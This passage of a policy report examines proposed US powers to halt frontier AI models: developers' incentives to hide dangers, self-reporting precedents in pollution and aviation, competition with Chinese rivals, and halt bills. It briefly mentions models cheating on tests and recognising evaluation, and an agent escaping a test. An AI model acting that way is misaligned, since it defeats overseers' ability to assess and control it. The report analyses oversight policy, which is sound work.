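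Officials who discover a hidden danger may halt the model as well as fine the developer, and the inequality leaves out the loss from a halt. If they always halted the model, a penalty above $2 billion would be enough to deter concealment in the original example.

A bigger problem is that the developer may not know about the danger yet. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing one. If the penalty for silence is high enough to make the developer report what it finds, running the test adds an expected $60 million in halt costs. Skipping the test adds no cost unless the law requires testing. A severe penalty for silence can therefore discourage testing. Developers do have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do, but those reasons are weaker for dangers to third parties.

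### Have developers become more secretive?

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers had only days to study new models before release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits, which ruled out large tests. Axios reports that companies are racing to release models and that tests need ever more computing power, but it does not attribute the testers' reduced access to fear of a government halt.

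Developers' record on disclosure is mixed. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki incident, but after the June order it still warned Australia about the Medicare breach. After officials took Anthropic's best product offline, the company promised them earlier access and quick notice of jailbreaks, which suggests that a halt power can sometimes get governments more information.

None of these cases isolates the effect of a possible halt, and the Atlantic Council gives no example of a company that stopped sharing information because of that risk. The loss of information is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one. It would also be hard to observe, because a developer that skips a test leaves little evidence of what the test would have shown.

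### Lighter penalties for honest reports

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) present an economic model of a person who has done something harmful and can either report it or stay silent. A person who reports always pays a penalty, *r*, while one who stays silent pays a larger penalty, *s*, only if investigated, which happens with probability *p*. The person reports if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*. For example, with a 10% chance of investigation and a $3 billion penalty for silence, *r* could be as high as $300 million and the person would still report.

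If the government sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, people expect to pay the same amount as they would without the option to report, so they have no more reason to cause harm. Enforcement costs less because the government doesn't have to investigate those who come forward. People who dislike risk also benefit, since they can pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one.

A halt is hard to fit into this scheme because officials can reduce an honest developer's fine, but they can't let it release a dangerous model as a reward for honesty. They could waive fines for any danger the developer reports promptly and promise to lift the halt as soon as a fix works. But a developer that would lose more from the halt than from staying silent would still have reason to hide the danger. Kaplow and Shavell suggest in a footnote that rewards for telling the truth could improve on their scheme, though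 governments don't usually offer them. One such reward would be to pay part of a developer's losses from a halt, but taxpayers might object to compensating a company for building something dangerous.

The model also assumes that people know what they have done. A developer that skipped the test doesn't know whether it has a problem to report, so leniency for reporting has to come with a duty to test.

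### What happened when polluters reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency has used this kind of leniency since 1995. Its Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for a facility that finds its own violation, reports it promptly, fixes it and takes steps to prevent another. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared changes at 688 facilities that had reported themselves with changes at facilities that had not. The study matched each self-reporting facility to others in the same industry with the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, which gave a sample of 19,986 facilities in all.

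After reporting themselves, facilities had about 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, relative to the comparison group, and regulators inspected them 17% less often. Facilities with clean records accounted for most of the improvement, with 23% fewer releases. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by only 7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

These results are encouraging, but a manager who reports a violation may already be improving the plant for other reasons, and matching on past records can't rule that out. The figures on releases also come from the facilities' own reports. A revised version of the study (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that self-reported also complied better with the rules.

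*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies also believe that regulators might catch them.

Too much leniency towards developers that report problems may backfire. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarises research which found that reducing penalties for manufacturers that reported their own violations lowered pollution, while granting them immunity generally raised it. A developer with full immunity might likewise take less care to avoid a danger, because reporting the danger would protect it from any penalty.

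This evidence differs most from the AI case in how serious the violations were. Many companies used the Audit Policy to admit paperwork failures, such as not reporting chemical emissions or mislabelling hazardous materials. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or might have posed an imminent and substantial danger, which danger notices would most often concern. The studies therefore support leniency for missed deadlines and minor incidents, but provide little evidence about how a company would behave if it could lose its main product by reporting a problem.

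### Pilots, immunity and NASA

Aviation regulators had to persuade people to report serious mistakes. According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), many near collisions went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared punishment. The agency then promised immunity to everyone involved in any reported near collision. It ended the policy in 1971 because later reports had only confirmed its early findings, according to the official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

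A crash that killed 92 people in December 1974 helped revive the idea. In 1975 the FAA offered immunity for reports about a much wider range of hazards, but few pilots or other aviation workers submitted any. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to distrust, because people who had contributed to the earlier study of near collisions believed the FAA had manipulated or left out some of their data.

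In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA's analysts removed the names, aiming to do so within 72 hours, and did not look for breaches of aviation rules. But they passed on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but it had to find the evidence elsewhere. The system's director told General Aviation News (2012) that prosecuting people for what they reported "would doom it from the beginning".

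The Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than 1.8 million reports by October 2021 and was getting about 100,000 a year (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). The FAA had offered immunity in 1975 too, so the switch to NASA probably made a large difference. But aviation organisations also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, so the effect of NASA's role is hard to isolate.

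The number of reports also doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 government review that found no formal national programme for measuring the system's effectiveness. A 1979 evaluation found that aviation organisations saw significant safety benefits, while the FAA's own answers were mostly negative. The FAA thought immunity kept it from enforcing its rules properly, and its administrator tried to end immunity that year. He settled for a smaller change after pilots' groups and a congressional subcommittee objected.

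NASA's reporting system could protect pilots by hiding their names among thousands of others. So few firms build frontier models that a description of a new model's abilities would often identify its developer. Officials also have to know which model to halt, so anonymous reporting like NASA's would be more useful for near misses, such as an agent that briefly escaped a test and did no damage. A body with no power to order halts could collect these reports and publish the lessons for other developers.

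### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer that fears a halt on release can delay the release and keep using the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. If the law covers only release, a developer could use a model that officials had rejected to write software, automate research and train the next model. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the paper, warns that companies might put internal systems to work before fully assessing them. Such a system could become a serious threat long before regulators knew about it.

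The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions support this concern, since both involved models running inside OpenAI.

Few developers could afford to hide their best model for long, because they have large computing bills and would lose customers to rivals. The exception is a model that speeds up AI research so much that its developer gains more from using it than from selling it. Faster AI research is one of the four dangers Amodei wants evaluators to test for, so a release ban would be least effective against a model that regulators have particular reason to worry about.

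METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends earlier tests and better forecasts of model capabilities, with less emphasis on tests just before release. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, also thinks the public has a right to know what companies have built. Its example is an internal image generator that makes photorealistic pictures of anything users request. People who know such a system exists can be suitably sceptical of images online.

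Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would separate the tests from releases. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she argues that any test or approval required before a launch "could easily turn out to be rushed" because companies have a strong incentive to launch quickly. Unreleased models also need attention, because staff could misuse them or adversaries could obtain them. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter.

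If assessments follow a calendar instead of waiting for a notice, a developer can't avoid them by postponing a release, and being assessed doesn't imply that anything is wrong. But if assessments are quarterly, a company could build, use and replace a model between two of them, since a quarter is 13 weeks and the median lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities lasts about seven. It could also schedule a training run to finish just after an assessment. Requiring an extra assessment whenever a new internal model is much more capable than the last one assessed could close most of this gap. Open-weight models would still need a check before release.

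Some rules already require developers to report on their internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a common format for the reports required by three regulatory frameworks. These reports describe a developer's safeguards and the risks that remain. They tell officials about models the public never sees, but developers write the reports themselves and can still be tempted to leave things out.

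### How officials could learn without a notice

Mandatory tests would make it harder for developers to avoid a danger notice by not checking for dangers. If every developer above a threshold had to run the same tests for biological and cyber risks, running them would no longer put a careful company at a disadvantage. Developers could still run the tests badly. A model given one attempt at a hacking task and no software tools may fail, even if it would succeed with ten attempts and the right tools. The law would have to set test conditions like these and update them as models change, or require an independent evaluator to run the tests.

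Outside evaluators need enough access to test models properly. A right to test is worth little if it lasts three days and the connection cuts out after a few hundred requests. A law could guarantee a minimum period and a minimum amount of computing power, although wider access would also increase the risk of leaks. Axios reports that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them, so even with generous access, a model can look safe when both the developer and the evaluator have acted honestly.

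Employees may know about dangers that outside tests miss, as some did at OpenAI before the German wiki incident became public and at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Whistleblower protection would let them take such information to a regulator without losing their jobs or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If it raised the chance of discovering a developer's silence in the earlier example from 10% to 30%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion instead of $3 billion.

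Even with such protection, employees could still have reasons to keep quiet. An employee who owns shares in the company could lose a lot of money if a report led to a long halt, and one whose name became known might struggle to find work at the few other frontier developers. A confidential channel to a body outside the halting agency, as in aviation, would reduce the second risk. Staff also can't report results from tests their employer never ran.

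The Atlantic Council recommends that the thresholds for government review not depend on what companies volunteer. Officials could start a review when a model's training compute passes a set amount, when an outside researcher demonstrates a dangerous ability, or when a victim reports an attack. A developer would then gain less by hiding a bad result, because the review would happen anyway. But compute is a rough guide to danger, and victims can report an attack only after some harm has occurred.

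Officials may also learn little from a review once it starts. The Atlantic Council wants BIS to restrict a model only after CAISI has made a written finding, but CAISI currently needs developers to agree before it can test their models. Unless Congress gave CAISI a right of access, a developer could block a halt by refusing the test.

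## Would developers move abroad or foreign rivals gain?

Critics of halt authority often warn that it would drive AI development abroad or give China the lead. This warning combines three claims: developers will relocate, customers will switch to foreign models, and rival states will catch up. Any of these could happen without the others. A bank in Munich can drop an American model while the model's developer stays in San Francisco, and China can catch up without winning any American customers. The June order made foreign governments more wary of American models. But published figures show no large switch away from them, and three weeks was too short for the United States to lose much of its lead.

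### What a developer would have to move

A company can register in another country within weeks, but moving its work is much harder. A frontier developer needs data centres with enormous amounts of power, which take years to build, and huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which come from Nvidia. Its researchers would have to move their families and get visas. Money is easier to move, but the company would still be bound by its debts and contracts. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cannot cancel most of its spending on computing infrastructure.

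According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A developer leaving America to avoid a halt would be unlikely to choose China, so it would have to compete for the remaining 10% or build its own data centres. It could also move its head office abroad and keep renting American data centres, but American officials could still reach its model weights.

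Taking a model's weights abroad counts as an export. A US rule of January 2025 requires licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, including those trained in other countries at facilities built around American chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but National Law Review found the text still in the regulations in July 2026. If officials began enforcing it, a developer could train a model in Dubai on Nvidia chips and still need an American licence to export the weights.

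A law can also apply to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. The EU AI Act works this way, so a developer that moves from Paris to Dubai still has the same duties if it sells to European customers. Enforcement is harder against a company with no staff or assets in the country, though officials can still stop local businesses from paying it. Officials have little power over an open-weight model published abroad, which anyone can download.

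Published accounts of the June order mention no developer that moved because of it, though a few months is a short time to judge. The law probably has more effect on where companies start or expand than on whether they leave. A founder choosing between London and San Francisco, or a developer choosing a site for its next data centre, can avoid a country much more cheaply than an established company can leave it.

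### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Companies have more often withheld a product from a market than moved abroad. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

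Italy offers the closest example of a government halt. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

These disputes concerned privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that its model was dangerous. Companies also have a reason to blame regulation for a delay, because users who miss a product may press for looser rules. Still, the cases suggest that the usual result for a country is a late or missing product. A developer would find it much harder to give up the American market than to launch late in Italy.

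### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The closest precedent for losing foreign customers is the US restriction on exporting encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits.

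A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans had 2^88 times as many possible values. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message that the export version of Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. American companies were then selling foreigners a product publicly known to be weak.

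The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of American computer executives, warned that the controls could cost the industry $30–60 billion in revenue by 2000. A National Research Council committee recommended looser controls in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) but thought nobody could estimate the losses with much confidence.

Foreign companies developed alternatives to American encryption products while the United States restricted exports. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in late 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Balenson worked for Network Associates, an American company that wanted to export its encryption products, but competitors could check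 the list. The count does not show how many customers the foreign products had, or how many of the products would have existed without the export controls.

Some encryption development also moved abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security, which itself stayed in California, opened an Australian subsidiary and hired local programmers to write strong encryption for foreign customers.

The government relaxed its export rules in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of 56-bit encryption for two years if companies promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after one technical review. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites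 into using weak keys left over from the export rules.

Nobody can test the $30–60 billion prediction because the government relaxed the controls along the way. American companies remained dominant in browsers and operating systems, so the worst fears did not come true. But the controls gave foreign companies a selling point and a reason to build substitutes.

The encryption controls are a better precedent for a lasting ban on foreign users than for a short halt, because they covered a whole class of products for years. Substitutes were also much easier to build, since a few good programmers could write strong encryption from published research, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But a foreign company can now download a Chinese open-weight model instead of starting from scratch.

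### How foreign governments reacted to losing Fable 5

The G7 met in France days after the June order. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He warned that American companies would lose value if Washington could switch off access overnight, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry.

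Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that the EU said the order showed the bloc's need for "technological sovereignty". Canada's leader pointed to the risk of relying on a few American companies. InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies need access to AI models to protect critical infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said leaders had discussed how countries could get an AI supply chain they control.

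Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but that the meeting produced no binding agreement.

Europe was already trying to depend less on American technology. AP notes that the European Commission had announced measures to reduce this dependence in the same month. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as "yet another boost" to that effort.

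Acting on the agenda will be difficult. Semafor put Mistral's reported valuation at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. Many national AI projects are also built on American or Chinese models, according to National Law Review. For example, the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a Qwen base. A country that wants to avoid being cut off by the United States may therefore depend on Chinese developers for its next upgrade, although nobody can take away the weights it has already downloaded.

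Legion, which sued over the order, says that losing access to Fable for its Canadian teams significantly hurt its business, according to Mondaq. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), a Dutch commentary, expected little immediate economic damage because the models had only just come out, but treated the order as a warning about software that a foreign government can cut off.

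### Did customers switch?

The evidence that looks worst for Anthropic comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about OpenRouter traffic, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last week of June. The share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the traffic Anthropic lost.

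The same figures support a less dramatic reading. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable's release, so about half of the fall only reversed the gain from the launch. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the halt began and charged about a tenth of Fable's price, so the model would probably have attracted customers without the halt. The five Chinese developers in the post's table together had 67.6% in Fable's release week and 65.8% at the end of June, so GLM may have taken much of its traffic from other Chinese models, though the table leaves out some developers.

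Chinese models were gaining share on OpenRouter long before June. According to Fortune (2026), American models' share fell from about 70% to 30% in a year, mainly because Chinese models offered better value. These shares count tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and cheap models process a lot of tokens for little money. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a similar service, shows that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, when they received less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, close to its April level.

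Spending data show no sign that American businesses left Anthropic. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which uses company spending records, found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June, the month of the halt, to 42.4%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put the share at 43.5% in July. Only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI in June used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, and 93.2% of those also paid Anthropic. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which uses the payments company's card data, found that OpenAI and Anthropic together received about 97.5% of spending on AI platforms in June and 97.8% in July.

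Ramp's count would miss a company that kept a small Anthropic subscription but moved most of its work elsewhere. More importantly, its data cover American businesses, while foreign ones have the most to fear from another nationality rule. Large companies also take months to change suppliers. So the evidence rules out a sudden mass departure of American customers, but Anthropic could still be slowly losing foreign ones.

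### How far behind are rival models?

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also give a rough idea of China's lag. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The four-month estimate may therefore understate the lag.

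The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, but its estimate covered only cyber tasks. National Law Review reports that in May CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. But private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies whose versions can perform slightly worse.

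The table compares these estimates with the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline.

| Estimate | Lag | 19 days as a share of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | 16% |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks only | 4–7 months | 9–16% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | 8% |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months | 6–8% |

Even the highest share overstates the loss from the halt, because Anthropic could keep training its next model while Fable was offline. The June order did interfere with development somewhat, since it also barred the company's foreign employees from using Fable and Mythos.

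If a 19-day halt delayed development by a tenth of the halt's length, for example, the developer would lose about two days. It would take more than 60 such halts to use up a four-month lead. If a 180-day halt delayed development by half its length, the developer would lose 90 days, and two such halts would more than use up the lead.

The competitiveness objection is much stronger against a ban on training than against a power to halt deployments. The Standard describes a House bill, H.R. 10538, that would stop companies from training, modifying or deploying unreleased advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. If that took four months and foreign developers kept working, a four-month American lead could disappear.

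### What the halted developer loses

A developer that loses sales has less to spend on its next model. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that the order hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

In its first month back, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models. If that share applied to all of Anthropic's July revenue, Fable earned roughly $20 million a day, or $390 million over 19 days. Anthropic probably lost less than that, because many customers could use its older Opus 4.8 instead. Even after Fable returned, customers in Ramp's July data spent 3.5 times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

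Analysts and investors Hammond interviewed mostly blamed Fable's modest sales on its price, and considered political uncertainty secondary. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data retention rules the administration imposed, which suggests that conditions on a model can hurt its sales after a halt ends.

The developer also loses feedback. *How far behind are open models* suggests that closed developers benefit from seeing how businesses use their products. Analysts cited by IO+ think Anthropic trained Mythos partly on conversations in which programmers tried a fix, reported that it had failed and tried again, though this is a guess because Anthropic keeps its methods secret. Anthropic lost only part of this feedback during the three weeks without Fable, since its other models stayed online.

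Investors seem to have recovered from the shock in time for Anthropic's huge stock-market listing in November. They might react differently if officials halted every major release. A developer that expects to lose a month of sales from each model, and can't predict when, will find it harder to borrow for data centres. Smaller American developers would have this problem first, because they have fewer older models to sell during a halt.

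### Rivals can copy a released model

Releasing a model can itself help rivals catch up through distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

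Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on exports to China, so it has reasons to stress the threat. But if the accusation is right, a halt also delays the copying, because nobody can query a model that is offline. Part of the four-month lag would then begin only when the model is released, so a 19-day delay would hold back both the American model and its Chinese imitation. The halt would do little to slow rivals if they could learn nearly as much from another American model that is still available.

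Amodei credits US controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with much of America's overall lead, and wants to tighten them. If he is right, selling China more chips could narrow that lead more than delaying a US model by a few weeks. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the controls, so access to chips can't be the only factor.

### China's own approval rules

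Chinese developers also need official clearance, but for different reasons. Since 15 August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. This is legally a filing rather than a licence, but in practice regulators examine the model first, and a company can't lawfully launch such a service until it completes the process.

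Much of the examination concerns political and other prohibited content. Under the accompanying technical standard, for example, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that call for refusal. The rules exempt research and development, as well as services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model, use it internally and serve foreign customers without this clearance.

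American developers would not be the only ones facing government review, since China has rules of its own. But those rules are weak evidence that China would hold back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and they do little to limit China's competition for customers abroad.

### What would show that a halt had changed the competition?

If a developer moved its research staff or training runs abroad and withdrew from the market whose law it was avoiding, that would be much better evidence of relocation than a new registered office.

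The best way to test whether a halt drives customers away would be to compare the same developer's American and foreign sales. Fable's shutdown affected both groups, but foreign customers had more reason to fear another one. If monthly growth in American sales fell from 10% to 8% after a halt, while growth in foreign sales fell from 10% to 4%, the extra four-point fall would suggest that foreigners were leaving because of the nationality rule, unless a cheap competitor had launched mainly in their markets at the same time.

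A change in the lead over rivals would be much harder to detect. Epoch AI's estimate of 8 points in four months is about 2 points a month, so even a 19-day halt that stopped all progress would set developers back only about 1.3 points. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open-weight model, is almost 11 points wide. Researchers would need to see rivals' lag shrink faster than it already was, on several private tests and after repeated halts.

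The sales comparison may be possible sooner, because Anthropic, as a listed company, has to report its American and foreign revenue separately in its annual accounts.

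## Which legal limits would make the power harder to misuse?

Congress could give officials the power to halt a model and still restrict how they use that power. A law can name the dangers that justify a halt, require written reasons, make orders expire and let an outside body overturn them. These limits make abuse harder, but most of them can also keep a dangerous model online longer. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several designs, but Congress had passed none.

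### What legislators could choose from

The two most detailed bills both reached the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after certain incidents. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

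In mid-September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases, but no text was public (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Sanders and Casar summarise a far more drastic bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written its rules.

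Two more designs come from outside Congress. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) offers legislators a set of powers and safeguards to choose from and combine. The Atlantic Council proposes restricting how BIS uses its existing export controls.

The first table shows when officials could act under each proposal.

| Proposal | Who decides | Which models | Trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
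| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | A listed incident that has already happened outside testing | A determination that it happened |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination, then a written finding |
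| Anthropic | An agency, or a court at its request | Models above 10^25 operations, from developers over a revenue or spending threshold | Any of four listed violations | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or an evaluation that found significant risk |
| Atlantic Council | BIS, after a CAISI finding | Deployed models | Broad, ongoing harm | A written finding |
| Senate draft | Not settled | The most advanced models | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Not published |
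| Sanders and Casar | Congress, then a new agency | Superintelligence, and advanced AI during the pause | None for the ban or the pause | None for the ban or the pause |

The second table shows what would happen after an order.

| Proposal | How long it lasts | Appeal | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No limit | To the same department within 48 hours; to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | $20 million a day |
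| FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A hearing in the department, then federal court | $10 million a day per violation; 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Anthropic | Until the developer corrects the violation | Expedited court review | Fines tied to global revenue |
| Atlantic Council | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | A process set out in public criteria | Not specified |
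| Senate draft | Not published | Federal court | Not published |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban permanent; pause until rules are ready | Not described in the summary | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |

Many other proposals would not give the government power to stop deployments. OpenAI's June plan would let CAISI advise on deployments but not block them. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several such bills. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up government-led testing, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a standards agency write guidance for organisations that use AI agents, and two other bills would let victims of AI hacking sue.

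Both House bills went to committee. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act in November. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting that bill by 1 December and might proceed without Obernolte. The changes they list concern state laws, incident reports and self-improving AI, not the halt power. The sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

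### Limits on when officials can act

The main protection against halts over unwelcome opinions, or at the urging of industries that want a competitor banned, is a statute that allows halts only for a short list of dangers. The FRONTIER Act counts only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An official who disliked a model's answers about the president would struggle to justify a halt under that definition.

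A narrow list will leave out some real dangers. If criminals used a model for 200 separate attacks that each caused $10 million in damage, the total would reach $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The FRONTIER Act also doesn't list automated AI research, one of the four risks in Anthropic's framework. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, defines superintelligence so broadly that some people would argue current models already qualify. Its definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

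Publishing the criteria for stopping a deployment would make the power less secret and more predictable. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria to specify which abilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency rather than a fixable bug, how long the notice period is, and how to appeal. Developers could then plan for the rules, and outsiders could judge whether officials had followed them. But developers could tune a model to score just below a published threshold, and the thresholds would need frequent updates.

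If the Secretary has published methods for judging a risk, the FRONTIER Act requires him to apply them before making a final finding. But the section on emergency orders doesn't require him to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion could avoid this limit by not publishing them.

A written finding makes pretexts harder to maintain, because officials have to commit to their reasons before a dispute begins. In the Pentagon case, for example, the late technical memo counted against the government. But a finding takes time to write, and attackers can learn from a detailed one where a model is weak. The FRONTIER Act addresses both problems by allowing a provisional order before the full finding and letting the Secretary redact final orders when publishing them. It requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never see the reasons for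 a short halt.

### Separating the tester from the enforcer

If one agency tests a model and another decides whether to halt it, a company or politician has to influence both to get the result they want. The Atlantic Council would have CAISI do the testing and BIS make the decision.

Requiring two agencies to agree to a halt prevents more unjustified halts but also blocks more justified ones. Suppose each agency would approve 20% of unjustified halts and 80% of justified ones, and they decide independently. Both would approve 4% of the unjustified halts and 64% of the justified ones, so they would miss 36% of real dangers, compared with 20% for one agency acting alone.

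CAISI and BIS are not independent in practice because both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. The Atlantic Council also acknowledges that CAISI has too little money and no confirmed director. The FRONTIER Act would separate the roles even less. The Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security and would have to consult them, but could ignore their advice.

Anthropic describes a stricter option, which it calls "cabined discretion". The agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation had found a significant catastrophic risk. It could not act on its own view of the risk. This would make a politically motivated halt difficult, but it would also leave the agency powerless if a qualified evaluator with full access made an honest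 mistake or was lenient with a client.

### Telling Congress

Requiring notice to Congress makes an order harder to keep secret and has few drawbacks apart from the risk of leaks. The Atlantic Council would give officials 48 hours to send their finding to the commerce and intelligence committees. The FRONTIER Act allows three days and requires a copy of the order with its basis, unclassified as far as practicable. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report but sets no deadline.

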